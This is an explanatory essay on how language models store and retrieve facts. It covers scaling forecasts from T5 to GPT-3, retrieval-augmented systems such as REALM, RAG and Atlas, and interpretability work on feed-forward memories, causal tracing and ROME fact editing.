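The check could have missed web pages that reworded a trivia question, as in the overlaps that Lewis and colleagues found for T5, because one changed word in the middle of a question can be enough to break up a run of ten. But any such page would have been among hundreds of billions of tokens in GPT-3's training data, whereas T5 was fine-tuned on questions and answers alone.

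### A forecast from the T5 scores

In February 2020, anyone could have used the T5 results to estimate how a 175-billion-parameter model would do. The first version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues gives scores for models from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, a range of 5.6 doublings. Going from 11 billion to 175 billion takes another four. If each doubling adds the same number of points as before, the forecast for Natural Questions is

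$$34.5+4\times\frac{34.5-27.0}{5.6}\approx 40$$

The table does the same for the other two sets.

| Question set | T5, 220 million | T5, 11 billion | Gain per doubling | Forecast for 175 billion | GPT-3, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.0 | 34.5 | 1.3 | 40 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 29.1 | 37.4 | 1.5 | 43 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 29.1 | 50.1 | 3.7 | 65 | 71.2 |

The forecast is 10 points too high on Natural Questions, 6 points too low on TriviaQA and nearly right on WebQuestions. The final version of the T5 paper, which came out that October, reported lower scores, and with those the forecast for Natural Questions would have been 37. Roberts and colleagues made no such forecast. It is a reconstruction that assumes the larger model would be fine-tuned as T5 was.

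The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is almost the same size as the largest T5, but it scored 13.5 points lower on Natural Questions and 7.4 points higher on TriviaQA. The forecasts were therefore off before any extrapolation to a larger size. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 gained 3.7 points per doubling on TriviaQA, exactly the rate a forecaster would have taken from T5, so the TriviaQA forecast was too low only because its starting point was too low. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 gained 2.4 points per doubling, faster than T5, and made up some of the gap.

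There are four candidate explanations for the different starting points.

T5 was fine-tuned on thousands of questions from each set, while GPT-3 saw only 64 examples at a time. This probably explains much of GPT-3's shortfall on Natural Questions, where T5 scored only about 15% on new questions. GPT-3's 29.9% may therefore reflect more recall from pre-training than T5's higher score does. But TriviaQA has about as many test questions that repeat training questions, so the lack of fine-tuning should have hurt GPT-3 there too, and something else must have more than made up for it.

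**Training text.** Quiz writers tend to ask about things that many people have written about. Brown and colleagues say Natural Questions leans towards very fine-grained knowledge from Wikipedia, which made up only 3% of GPT-3's training mix, although it was repeated more than three times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many relevant documents were in its pre-training data. This finding fits GPT-3's better results on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. It doesn't explain why GPT-3's text would have been so much better for trivia than T5's, especially since T5 trained on about three times as many tokens.

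TriviaQA accepts many versions of an answer. For the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, it accepts "Duchamp", "Marcel Duchamp" and "R. Mutt", a pseudonym he used, among others. Natural Questions is stricter. Brown and colleagues cite a question about who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*, where the target is the actress's birth name, followed by her dates and the words "known professionally as Della Reese". A model that answered "Della Reese" would get no credit. Strict matching lowers the score more for a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning teaches a model the annotators' habits.

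Mismatched test splits did not cause the error. Brown and colleagues used the same splits as Roberts and colleagues, and GPT-3 scored 71.2% on both TriviaQA's development questions and its official test server. A mismatch could have produced the whole error, because T5's scores differ by about 8 points between the public questions and the official test.

Fine-tuning and answer format together could explain the Natural Questions result. The TriviaQA result is harder to explain, and training text is the best remaining explanation. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the same questions would have separated these effects, but Brown and colleagues left that for future work.

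### First reactions

In a first post in late May 2020, nostalgebraist called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and was unimpressed by the few-shot results. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that larger models would become more capable, and that GPT-3 confirmed this. Another commenter, dxu, asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted beforehand for a 175-billion-parameter model. Nostalgebraist answered that existing trends would continue and that fine-tuning would still beat prompting by a wide margin on most tasks. Dxu objected that this prediction was trivial unless it specified how far the trends would continue.

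The objection applies to nearly everyone in the debate. Extrapolating from T5 takes a few minutes and gives numbers that GPT-3's results could contradict, but neither side in this exchange cited any such forecast made in advance.

One fairly clear statement on the other side came from a paper earlier in 2020, which Brown and colleagues cite. It pointed to the small gains from doubling model size on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score on that test from 68% to 76% without examples and to 86% with them. LAMBADA doesn't test factual recall, though, so the paper's argument is weak evidence of what the skeptics expected on trivia.

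The blogger Gwern was far more enthusiastic. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats GPT-3's ability to pick up tasks from examples as more important than the extra facts it had learned. Gwern also admitted having expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but this admission came after the result, so it can't count as a forecast.

The essay predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be feasible and useful, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race". The second forecast was wrong, as companies were soon competing to train much larger models. The first is harder to check, because developers of the leading models have mostly stopped publishing parameter counts.

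### A source of facts that never declined to answer

OpenAI began giving outsiders access to GPT-3 that summer. In July, Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* found that it was good at obscure trivia but tended to give wrong answers instead of replying that it didn't know. Asked who was president of the United States in 1700, it named William Penn. It named James I for 1620 and Queen Elizabeth for 1600.

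These mistakes contain much correct information. Penn founded Pennsylvania, and James and Elizabeth ruled England in the years given. GPT-3 had stored relevant facts about each date but still failed to reject a false premise. TriviaQA can't reveal this problem because all its questions have answers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" that month and said GPT-3 "sometimes makes very silly mistakes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) went further in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, arguing that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". In Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), Raphaël Millière drew on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. These criticisms are consistent with GPT-3's score of 71% on TriviaQA, because a source can be right about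 most trivia questions and still be unsafe to rely on if it sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied to Marcus and Davis that their examples were linguistic mistakes and that ten times more data would fix them. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (March 2022) described a retest in which GPT-3 had to explain a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier rambled about the prices of corn and krill, but now it replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post suggested that OpenAI might have corrected the answers by hand. OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback by then, which could have produced the same change. Under either explanation, the improvement isn't evidence about the effect of more data.

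Among researchers the reception was warmer. The NeurIPS conference named the paper by Brown and colleagues an Outstanding Paper of 2020.

### Predictions from 2021 and how they have fared

Nostalgebraist wrote the second essay in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November. Its main claim is that scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. OpenAI researchers had reported that models with about 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, and that only models with about 3 billion got the order right. For one test, Nostalgebraist instead gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of presidents with their dates in office and looked at how each model ranked the possible first tokens of the next name. The smaller models often ranked the correct token in their top ten.

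So the small models had probably stored more than the question-and-answer prompt showed. The result is weaker evidence for the general claim, because lists of presidents are among the most widely copied texts on the web and ten guesses leave room for luck. It would be a stretch to infer that the 125-million-parameter GPT-3, which got 7% of the TriviaQA questions right, had stored most of the answers that the largest version gave.

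Several of the predictions were specific enough to check:

- **Larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal".** The first half was right, since more than a billion people now use AI. The second half has aged badly.
- **They would stay weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it".** This was wrong about the systems that followed. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which is enough for a gold medal. But developers have added other kinds of training since 2021, so this doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.
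- **GPT-4 would still contradict itself.** The essay's example was a GPT-3 plot summary in which Dumbledore, the headmaster in the Harry Potter books, dies and later turns up alive. The prediction was right. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that the model still made up facts and made errors in reasoning.

In the 2020 discussion, nostalgebraist also expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting as a practical tool. Most people now type a request and never fine-tune a model themselves, although developers fine-tune the models heavily before releasing them.

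## Adding retrieval to language models

GPT-3 answered most trivia questions correctly from memory, but it gave no sources, and nobody could directly correct an individual wrong fact in it. In the same months of 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook were building language models that look things up in a separate store of text. Their papers cite the LAMA and T5 results, so they knew that parameters could hold facts, but they expected retrieval to do better.

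### The case for a separate memory

In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) argued for retrieval mainly on the grounds that a network of a given size can store only so much, so to add facts "one must train ever-larger networks, which can be prohibitively slow or expensive". It is also hard to tell which facts a network has stored, whereas a person can read a retrieved passage. The researchers thought users would need to see where an answer came from before they could trust it.

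Three months later, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, added two complaints about models that rely on their parameters. Such models "cannot easily expand or revise their memory", and they may hallucinate, which means that they produce plausible statements with no basis in fact. (Patrick Lewis, the lead author, also led the study of repeated test questions.)

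These statements appeared with the first results of the systems they were meant to justify, so they count as expectations about later systems, not as forecasts of those results. A separate memory was supposed to be easier to update, show its sources, reduce invented answers and cost less than a bigger model.

### From question to answer

Suppose the question is "Where was Dante born?" and the system has only two passages. Passage A states that Dante was born in Florence, and passage B states that he died in Ravenna after Florence exiled him. The numbers below are made up, but the procedure is the one in REALM.

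A network called an encoder turns the question into a vector, and a second encoder has already turned each passage into one. To score a passage *z* for a question *x*, the system takes the inner product of their vectors, *f*(*x*, *z*), which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If the question's vector is (2, 1), A's is (1.5, 0.5) and B's is (1, 0.5), the scores are 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B. The system then converts the scores into probabilities:

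$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x,z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{f(x,z')}}$$

This gives 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. A third network, the reader, takes the question together with one passage at a time and computes a probability for each possible answer *y*. Say it gives "Florence" 0.9 after reading A and 0.2 after reading B. The overall probability is the sum over passages, each weighted by its own probability:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)=0.73\times 0.9+0.27\times 0.2\approx 0.71$$

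Nobody has to label A as the right passage. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, and this pushes each passage's score up or down in proportion to

$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

Here *r* is about +0.19 for A and −0.19 for B. A passage's score rises if the correct answer is more probable with that passage than on average. If training widened the gap between the two scores from 1 to 2, the probability of "Florence" would rise to 0.82 even if the reader did not change. The reader also improves, because the same training step adjusts its parameters.

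REALM first learns this way from sentences with a name or date missing, and then from questions. One example in the paper is a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to draw with a ruler and compass because 3 is a certain kind of prime, with the name of that kind missing. BERT gave the correct word, "Fermat", a probability of about 1 in 90 trillion. REALM found a passage about 257, another Fermat prime, and with that passage the reader gave "Fermat" a probability of nearly 1. The weighted average over all the retrieved passages was only 0.129, so the retriever can't have given that passage more than about 13% of the weight.

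Summing over every passage is impractical with real data, so REALM searches 13 million passages from Wikipedia and sums over only the best few, five when it answers a question. Fast methods can find the largest inner products without computing them all. But every change to the passage encoder makes the stored vectors slightly out of date, so Guu and colleagues recomputed all 13 million about every 500 training steps. When they recomputed them 30 times less often, accuracy on a development set fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

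Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found a simpler way to train the retriever. They took questions already paired with a passage that answers them and trained two copies of BERT to produce vectors with a high inner product for each pair. For each question in a batch of 128, the passages for the other 127 served as wrong choices. Each question also had one harder wrong choice, a passage that shared many of the question's words but did not contain the answer.

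Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the advantage of comparing vectors with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" A word-matching retriever like DrQA's may miss a passage that calls Sauron "the villain", but "bad guy" and "villain" can have similar vectors. On Natural Questions, their retriever's top 20 passages included the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, a standard word-matching formula. A thousand training pairs were enough to beat BM25. Of the datasets they tested, BM25 did better only on SQuAD, probably because its questions reuse words from the passages their writers were looking at. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, people generally believed that this kind of retriever needed far more labelled pairs. But they report that belief in the paper that refutes it, so their account doesn't show that anyone had predicted failure.

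RAG joins this retriever to BART, the model that did badly on closed-book questions. Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and BART, leaving the passage vectors fixed to avoid the constant recomputing that REALM needs. RAG writes its answer instead of copying it from a passage as REALM does. It got 11.8% of Natural Questions questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, where a system that copies would get zero.

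One version of RAG can weight the passages differently for each token, which shows how it combines retrieved text with knowledge stored in its parameters. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it relied on one passage to begin the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another to begin *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out. BART alone, given "The Sun", could finish the title without any passage, so RAG was using the passages to start the titles and its parameters to complete them.

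### Size and accuracy in 2020

REALM scored 40.4% on Natural Questions with 330 million parameters, while T5 scored 34.5% with 11 billion. RAG scored 44.5% with 626 million, compared with about 29% for a T5 model of similar size. Retrieval helped less on WebQuestions, where RAG beat the best T5 model by less than a point and REALM scored four points below that T5 model. More training might have raised REALM's scores, since *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, a 2022 survey, cites later experiments showing that the model was undertrained.

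Parameter counts make these systems look smaller than they are. RAG also needs its 21 million passage vectors, which contain 15.3 billion numbers, more than T5 has parameters. The vectors took up about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. But searching them takes little compute, because a search uses only some of the numbers and can run on ordinary processors, while T5 has to run its whole network for every question.

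### BERT with a paragraph to read

REALM and RAG were trained to use passages. Petroni and colleagues tested whether BERT could use them without that training by adding a paragraph to each LAMA statement. Besides the unrelated passages described earlier, they tried three kinds of paragraph: one found by DrQA's retriever, one written by another language model, and an "oracle" paragraph taken from the Wikipedia text that accompanies each fact in LAMA. The table gives P@1 in percent for BERT-large.

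| Statements | No paragraph | Written by a model | Found by search | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth dates | 1.4 | 1.4 | 43.1 | 98.1 |
| Birthplaces | 16.1 | 8.5 | 43.5 | 70.6 |
| Capitals (one-to-one relations) | 74.5 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 91.1 |
| All of LAMA | 30.5 | 29.0 | 42.8 | 63.6 |

BERT predicted almost no birth dates correctly on its own, but it got nearly all of them right when given a paragraph that contained them. Its accuracy improved least on capitals, which it already predicted well. When a search supplied the paragraph, BERT beat DrQA overall (27.2%), although DrQA's reader had been trained to answer questions and BERT had not.

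On the Wikidata facts, the retrieved paragraph corrected BERT's answer 17.2% of the time but made a correct answer wrong 6.3% of the time. Paragraphs written by a model gave worse results on average than no paragraph. They tended to be fluent and on topic, and BERT's next-sentence prediction, which tests whether one text follows another, accepted at least 95% of them, whether or not they were true.

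### Changing the facts

Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing RAG's copy of Wikipedia would update its answers without retraining. They listed 82 positions, such as president of Peru, whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked RAG who held each one, giving it a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the older copy, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the newer copy, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders and 12% of the 2016 leaders.

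In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test that included a model without retrieval. Atlas is an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained jointly with a retriever. The test used questions whose answers changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton). The researchers fine-tuned Atlas and a closed-book T5 of the same size on 2017 answers. Atlas then got 57.7% of the 2017 test answers right, and T5 got 12.1%. When the researchers switched Atlas to the 2020 Wikipedia, it gave the new answer to 53.1% of the questions and the old one to 10.2%. T5, which had no documents to update, gave the new answer to 2.9%.

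This expectation held by a wide margin. The remaining 10% may come from Atlas's parameters or from the 2020 Wikipedia, since an article on a footballer also mentions his former clubs. Newer text can lower a score. On Natural Questions, whose answers date from around 2018, Atlas scored 45.1% with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and 41.3% with one from December 2021.

### Sources and invented answers

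A retrieval system can always display the passages it retrieved, but that doesn't prove the answer came from them. Izacard and colleagues read the passages Atlas retrieved for 50 questions it answered correctly on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. In 26% of cases a passage contained everything needed to answer, and in another 44% the passages were at least partly useful. In one case a passage contained the question itself with its answer. In the remaining 28% the passages contained nothing obviously helpful, so Atlas must have used its parameters or guessed. Readers can catch such answers only by checking the passages.

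The best evidence from 2020 on whether retrieval reduces invented answers is a comparison by human judges. RAG and BART each wrote quiz clues for the same 452 subjects, and the judges were encouraged to look things up. For Washington, BART wrote that the state has the most counties in the US, which is false. One version of RAG wrote that it is the only state named for a president. The judges found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%, and they rated both poor in 17.7%. Retrieval made invention much less common, roughly as Lewis and colleagues had claimed, but came far from eliminating it.

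### Can retrieval replace size?

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a DeepMind model with 7.5 billion parameters that could draw on a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the size of Wikipedia. After every 64 tokens, RETRO searches the database for similar passages and uses them, along with the text that followed them, to predict the next 64.

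RETRO predicted the text in the Pile, a large and varied collection, about as well as GPT-3 did, despite having 25 times fewer parameters. Retrieval helped as much as making the model about ten times larger, and the benefit did not shrink as models grew from 150 million to 7 billion parameters. But retrieval didn't help on mathematics problems or technical chat logs.

Part of the gain on some tests came from copying, because the database contained passages that overlapped with the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues checked for this by testing RETRO on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after they had collected the data. RETRO still did better than the same model without retrieval, so copying can't explain the whole gain. Storage is a larger drawback, because the facts that RETRO doesn't keep in its parameters sit in a database whose full index takes up 93 terabytes.

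Predicting text is also only loosely related to answering questions. The table lists scores on Natural Questions, including those of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model without retrieval. For this test, RETRO used 20 passages per question from the retriever by Karpukhin and colleagues, so its score is not evidence about the giant database.

| System | Parameters | Retrieval | Solved questions supplied | Exact match, % |
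|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO's baseline | 7 billion | no | full training set | 30.4 |
| RETRO | 7.5 billion | yes | full training set | 45.5 |
| Atlas | 11 billion | yes | full training set | 60.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | 64 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | no | 64 | 39.6 |
| Atlas | 11 billion | yes | 64 | 42.4 |

Atlas beat PaLM with about a fiftieth of the parameters. The comparison is slightly unfair to PaLM, because Atlas was fine-tuned on the 64 examples and PaLM only had them in its prompt. But fine-tuning alone can't explain much of the gap. In a smaller experiment with 3-billion-parameter models and a filtered version of the questions, T5 without retrieval scored 6.5% after the same fine-tuning.

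Adding a retriever only during fine-tuning raised that score to just 9.0%. Pre-training the model with retrieved passages as well raised it to 39.9%, and training the retriever along with the model raised it to 45.0%. Most of the benefit on real questions therefore depended on training the model to use retrieved passages. BERT needed no such training to fill gaps in LAMA, where the missing word often appears in the accompanying paragraph and the sentence around the gap is simple.

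Retrieval also helped on MMLU, but a larger model without it did much better. The smallest Atlas, with 770 million parameters, scored 38.9% with five examples per subject, compared with 36.1% for an 11-billion-parameter T5 without retrieval. The largest Atlas scored 47.9%, beating GPT-3's 43.9%. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and no retrieval, scored 67.5%. Chinchilla's training used about 14 times as much computation as Atlas's, and many MMLU questions require reasoning, which a retrieved passage can't supply.

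The 2020 argument about cost was therefore right that a small model with a search index could match a much larger one on trivia. But the expense of "ever-larger networks" did not prove prohibitive, and companies kept building them because greater size improved many abilities besides recall.

### Stored facts and search in 2026

Current assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have stored enormous numbers of facts and can also call a search engine. REALM and RAG retrieve passages for every question, but an assistant can either answer from its parameters or write a search query, read the results and search again if they are inadequate. When it searches, it usually links to the pages it used. The decision to search is important because a model that is overconfident in its stored facts may not search when it needs to.

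Two studies from 2026 examine how the two kinds of memory interact, though in much smaller models. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them databases of various sizes. A database with one token per parameter typically provided 91% of the largest gain they saw, and making it up to 20 times larger added little. RETRO had kept improving as its database grew to 1.75 trillion tokens, but that improvement was in text prediction, where a larger database is more likely to contain something nearly identical to the test text.

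Whether small or large models gained more from retrieval depended on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small models with little training, but on most of the multiple-choice tests it raised accuracy most in larger, better-trained models. A small model may give the correct answer a higher probability than before and still rank a wrong answer above it. The accuracy results are evidence against the idea that retrieval mainly compensates for small models' limited capacity to store facts.

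Singh and colleagues also filled the database with text the model had already trained on. This preserved 72 to 92% of the gain from new text, so most of the benefit in these experiments came from showing the model familiar material again. The arguments of 2020 had instead emphasized facts that the parameters lacked.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the opposite approach to T5 and tried to keep facts out of the parameters entirely. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became something like "Person74 was born in". An entity kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but not from one document to the next. The model could learn how biographies work without learning where particular people were born. The program missed about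 13% of names and left dates and numbers unchanged.

For each knowledgeless model, the researchers trained a normal one with the same design on the same amount of text, then fine-tuned both on each task. The table shows results in percent for a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens. In the last three rows, the model itself decided whether to search Wikipedia.

| Test | Normal model | Knowledgeless model |
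|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Natural Questions, passages always supplied | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, passages always supplied | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Natural Questions, optional search: accuracy | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| Share of questions on which it searched | 41 | 56 |
| Answers without support in the evidence | 21.5 | 13.2 |

The knowledgeless model recalled almost no facts but used retrieved passages better. It also searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training a model to recall facts makes it rely on memory when it should use the passages.

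Their further experiments make the cause less clear. They continued training a normal model on text with the names replaced. Its average closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so it kept most of its facts. Its average score on factual tests with the relevant text supplied rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, about three-quarters of the improvement that a fully knowledgeless model achieved. Another model, trained from the start with only half the names replaced, lost over a third of its closed-book accuracy and gained just 1.4 points with text supplied. If losing facts were what improved reading, the second model should have gained more than the first. Practice at following unfamiliar placeholders through a document may matter more, and a model could get that practice without losing the facts it has learned.

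No one has tried the method at the scale of a commercial model, which trains on trillions of tokens. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that normal models may keep an advantage when search fails or when a task requires well-established facts.

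## Experiments on how models store and recall facts

Researchers measured BERT's factual recall on LAMA in 2019, but the main accounts of how a language model stores a fact appeared between 2020 and 2023, too late to count as forecasts of the ability. These accounts can still help us judge whether someone who understood the mechanism in 2018 would have predicted that a model trained to fill in words could answer questions about the world.

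### Biographies of invented people

Researchers can't easily tell how a model trained on web text learned a fact, because the web contains quiz questions as well as encyclopedia articles. A model that correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned this from a biography or from a page containing the same question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program chose the first five at random and independently, so a model can't infer the birth city from anything else about a person and can give it reliably only if it has stored it.

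The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using about 50 templates for each attribute. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ", studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters from scratch on all the biographies and nothing else.
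2. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. They asked the same kinds of questions about the other half. The model had read these people's biographies but had never seen a question about them.

With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given the words before an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the date always came right after the name. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

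The researchers then changed the biographies but kept the model and the training procedure the same.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41 |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled each time | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had read only one version, the employer classifier's accuracy stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to work out Anya's employer from her birth date, university and other details, which let it complete the biography but not answer a question that contained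 only her name. When the model had read five varied versions, classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly right after the person's name.

The first model could reproduce every fact but could not answer questions about them, which shows the difference between encoding and recall unusually clearly. Wang and colleagues found that BART also failed to answer questions about paragraphs it could recite, possibly in part because it too had been trained on only one wording of each paragraph.

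Someone who knew all this in 2018 could have usefully predicted that models would recall facts that the web repeats in many forms and often fail on facts that it states only once. A more accurate forecast would have required knowing a great deal about the training text, including how it described other people. When the researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them was unchanged. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help. Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, with only one biography per person.

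The researchers also trained a BERT-style model. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, however varied the biographies were. When "Bellevue" is missing from "Bellevue, WA", the state is a better clue than the person's name, so the model learns to link the city to the state rather than to the person. LAMA could not have revealed this weakness because it allowed only one-word answers.

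### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The biography experiments identify conditions for recall but don't explain how the parameters hold a fact. BERT, T5 and the GPT models are all transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the layers' parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a lookup table that allows partial matches. Leaving out some constants, the output for a vector **x** is

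$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_i f(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Each **k** is a "key" that responds to a pattern in the text, and each **v** is the "value" that the layer adds when its key responds. Suppose the text is "The Space Needle is in the city of". When the model processes "Needle", the vector for that token already reflects the word "Space" before it. The next steps are as follows, with made-up numbers:

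1. The layer takes the inner product of the vector with every key. A key for the Space Needle gives 3, a key for towers gives 0.5, and a key for French text gives −2.
2. The function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves 3, 0.5 and 0.
3. The layer multiplies each value by its key's number and adds the results to the token's vector. The first value favors "Seattle" and the second favors "tall", so the result mainly favors "Seattle".
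4. Attention in a later layer copies this information to the last word, "of", and the model predicts "Seattle".

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an even simpler, hypothetical case in which a single weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. If real models worked this way, researchers could read their facts almost like the triples in a knowledge base.

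Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key, but the published examples are phrases and topics, such as television shows or military text ending in "base", rather than individual facts. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word in its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times the chance rate, but most values still did not simply store the next word. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word came from combining values and differed from the top word of every single one.

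### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a particular fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, so the model can no longer tell which landmark it is.
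3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The effect of the restored vector is

$$\mathrm{IE}=p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, one vector restored})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

A large effect suggests that the vector carries information needed for the answer. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

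Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in the largest version of GPT-2 by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention then carries the information to the end of the sentence.

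They tested this by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats one feed-forward matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it finds a new matrix that returns a "Paris" value **v**\* for the Space Needle's key **k**\*, while changing the results for the other keys *K* and values *V* as little as possible:

$$\text{minimize }\lVert\hat{W}K-V\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat{W}\mathbf{k}_*=\mathbf{v}_*$$

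On a standard editing test, the model gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after. In a harder test with false statements, the edits generally carried over to reworded prompts without changing the model's answers about other subjects.

### Doubts about where facts are stored

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works best in the layer where causal tracing locates it, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The average success score for the ROME editing method was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer they tested except the last, including layers far from where tracing had placed many of the facts. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Editing a layer can therefore override a fact, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer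 originally stored it.

Models may not need feed-forward layers to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, removed these layers from small GPT-2-style models. When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, they still stored about as much per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. With only 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut storage per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5.

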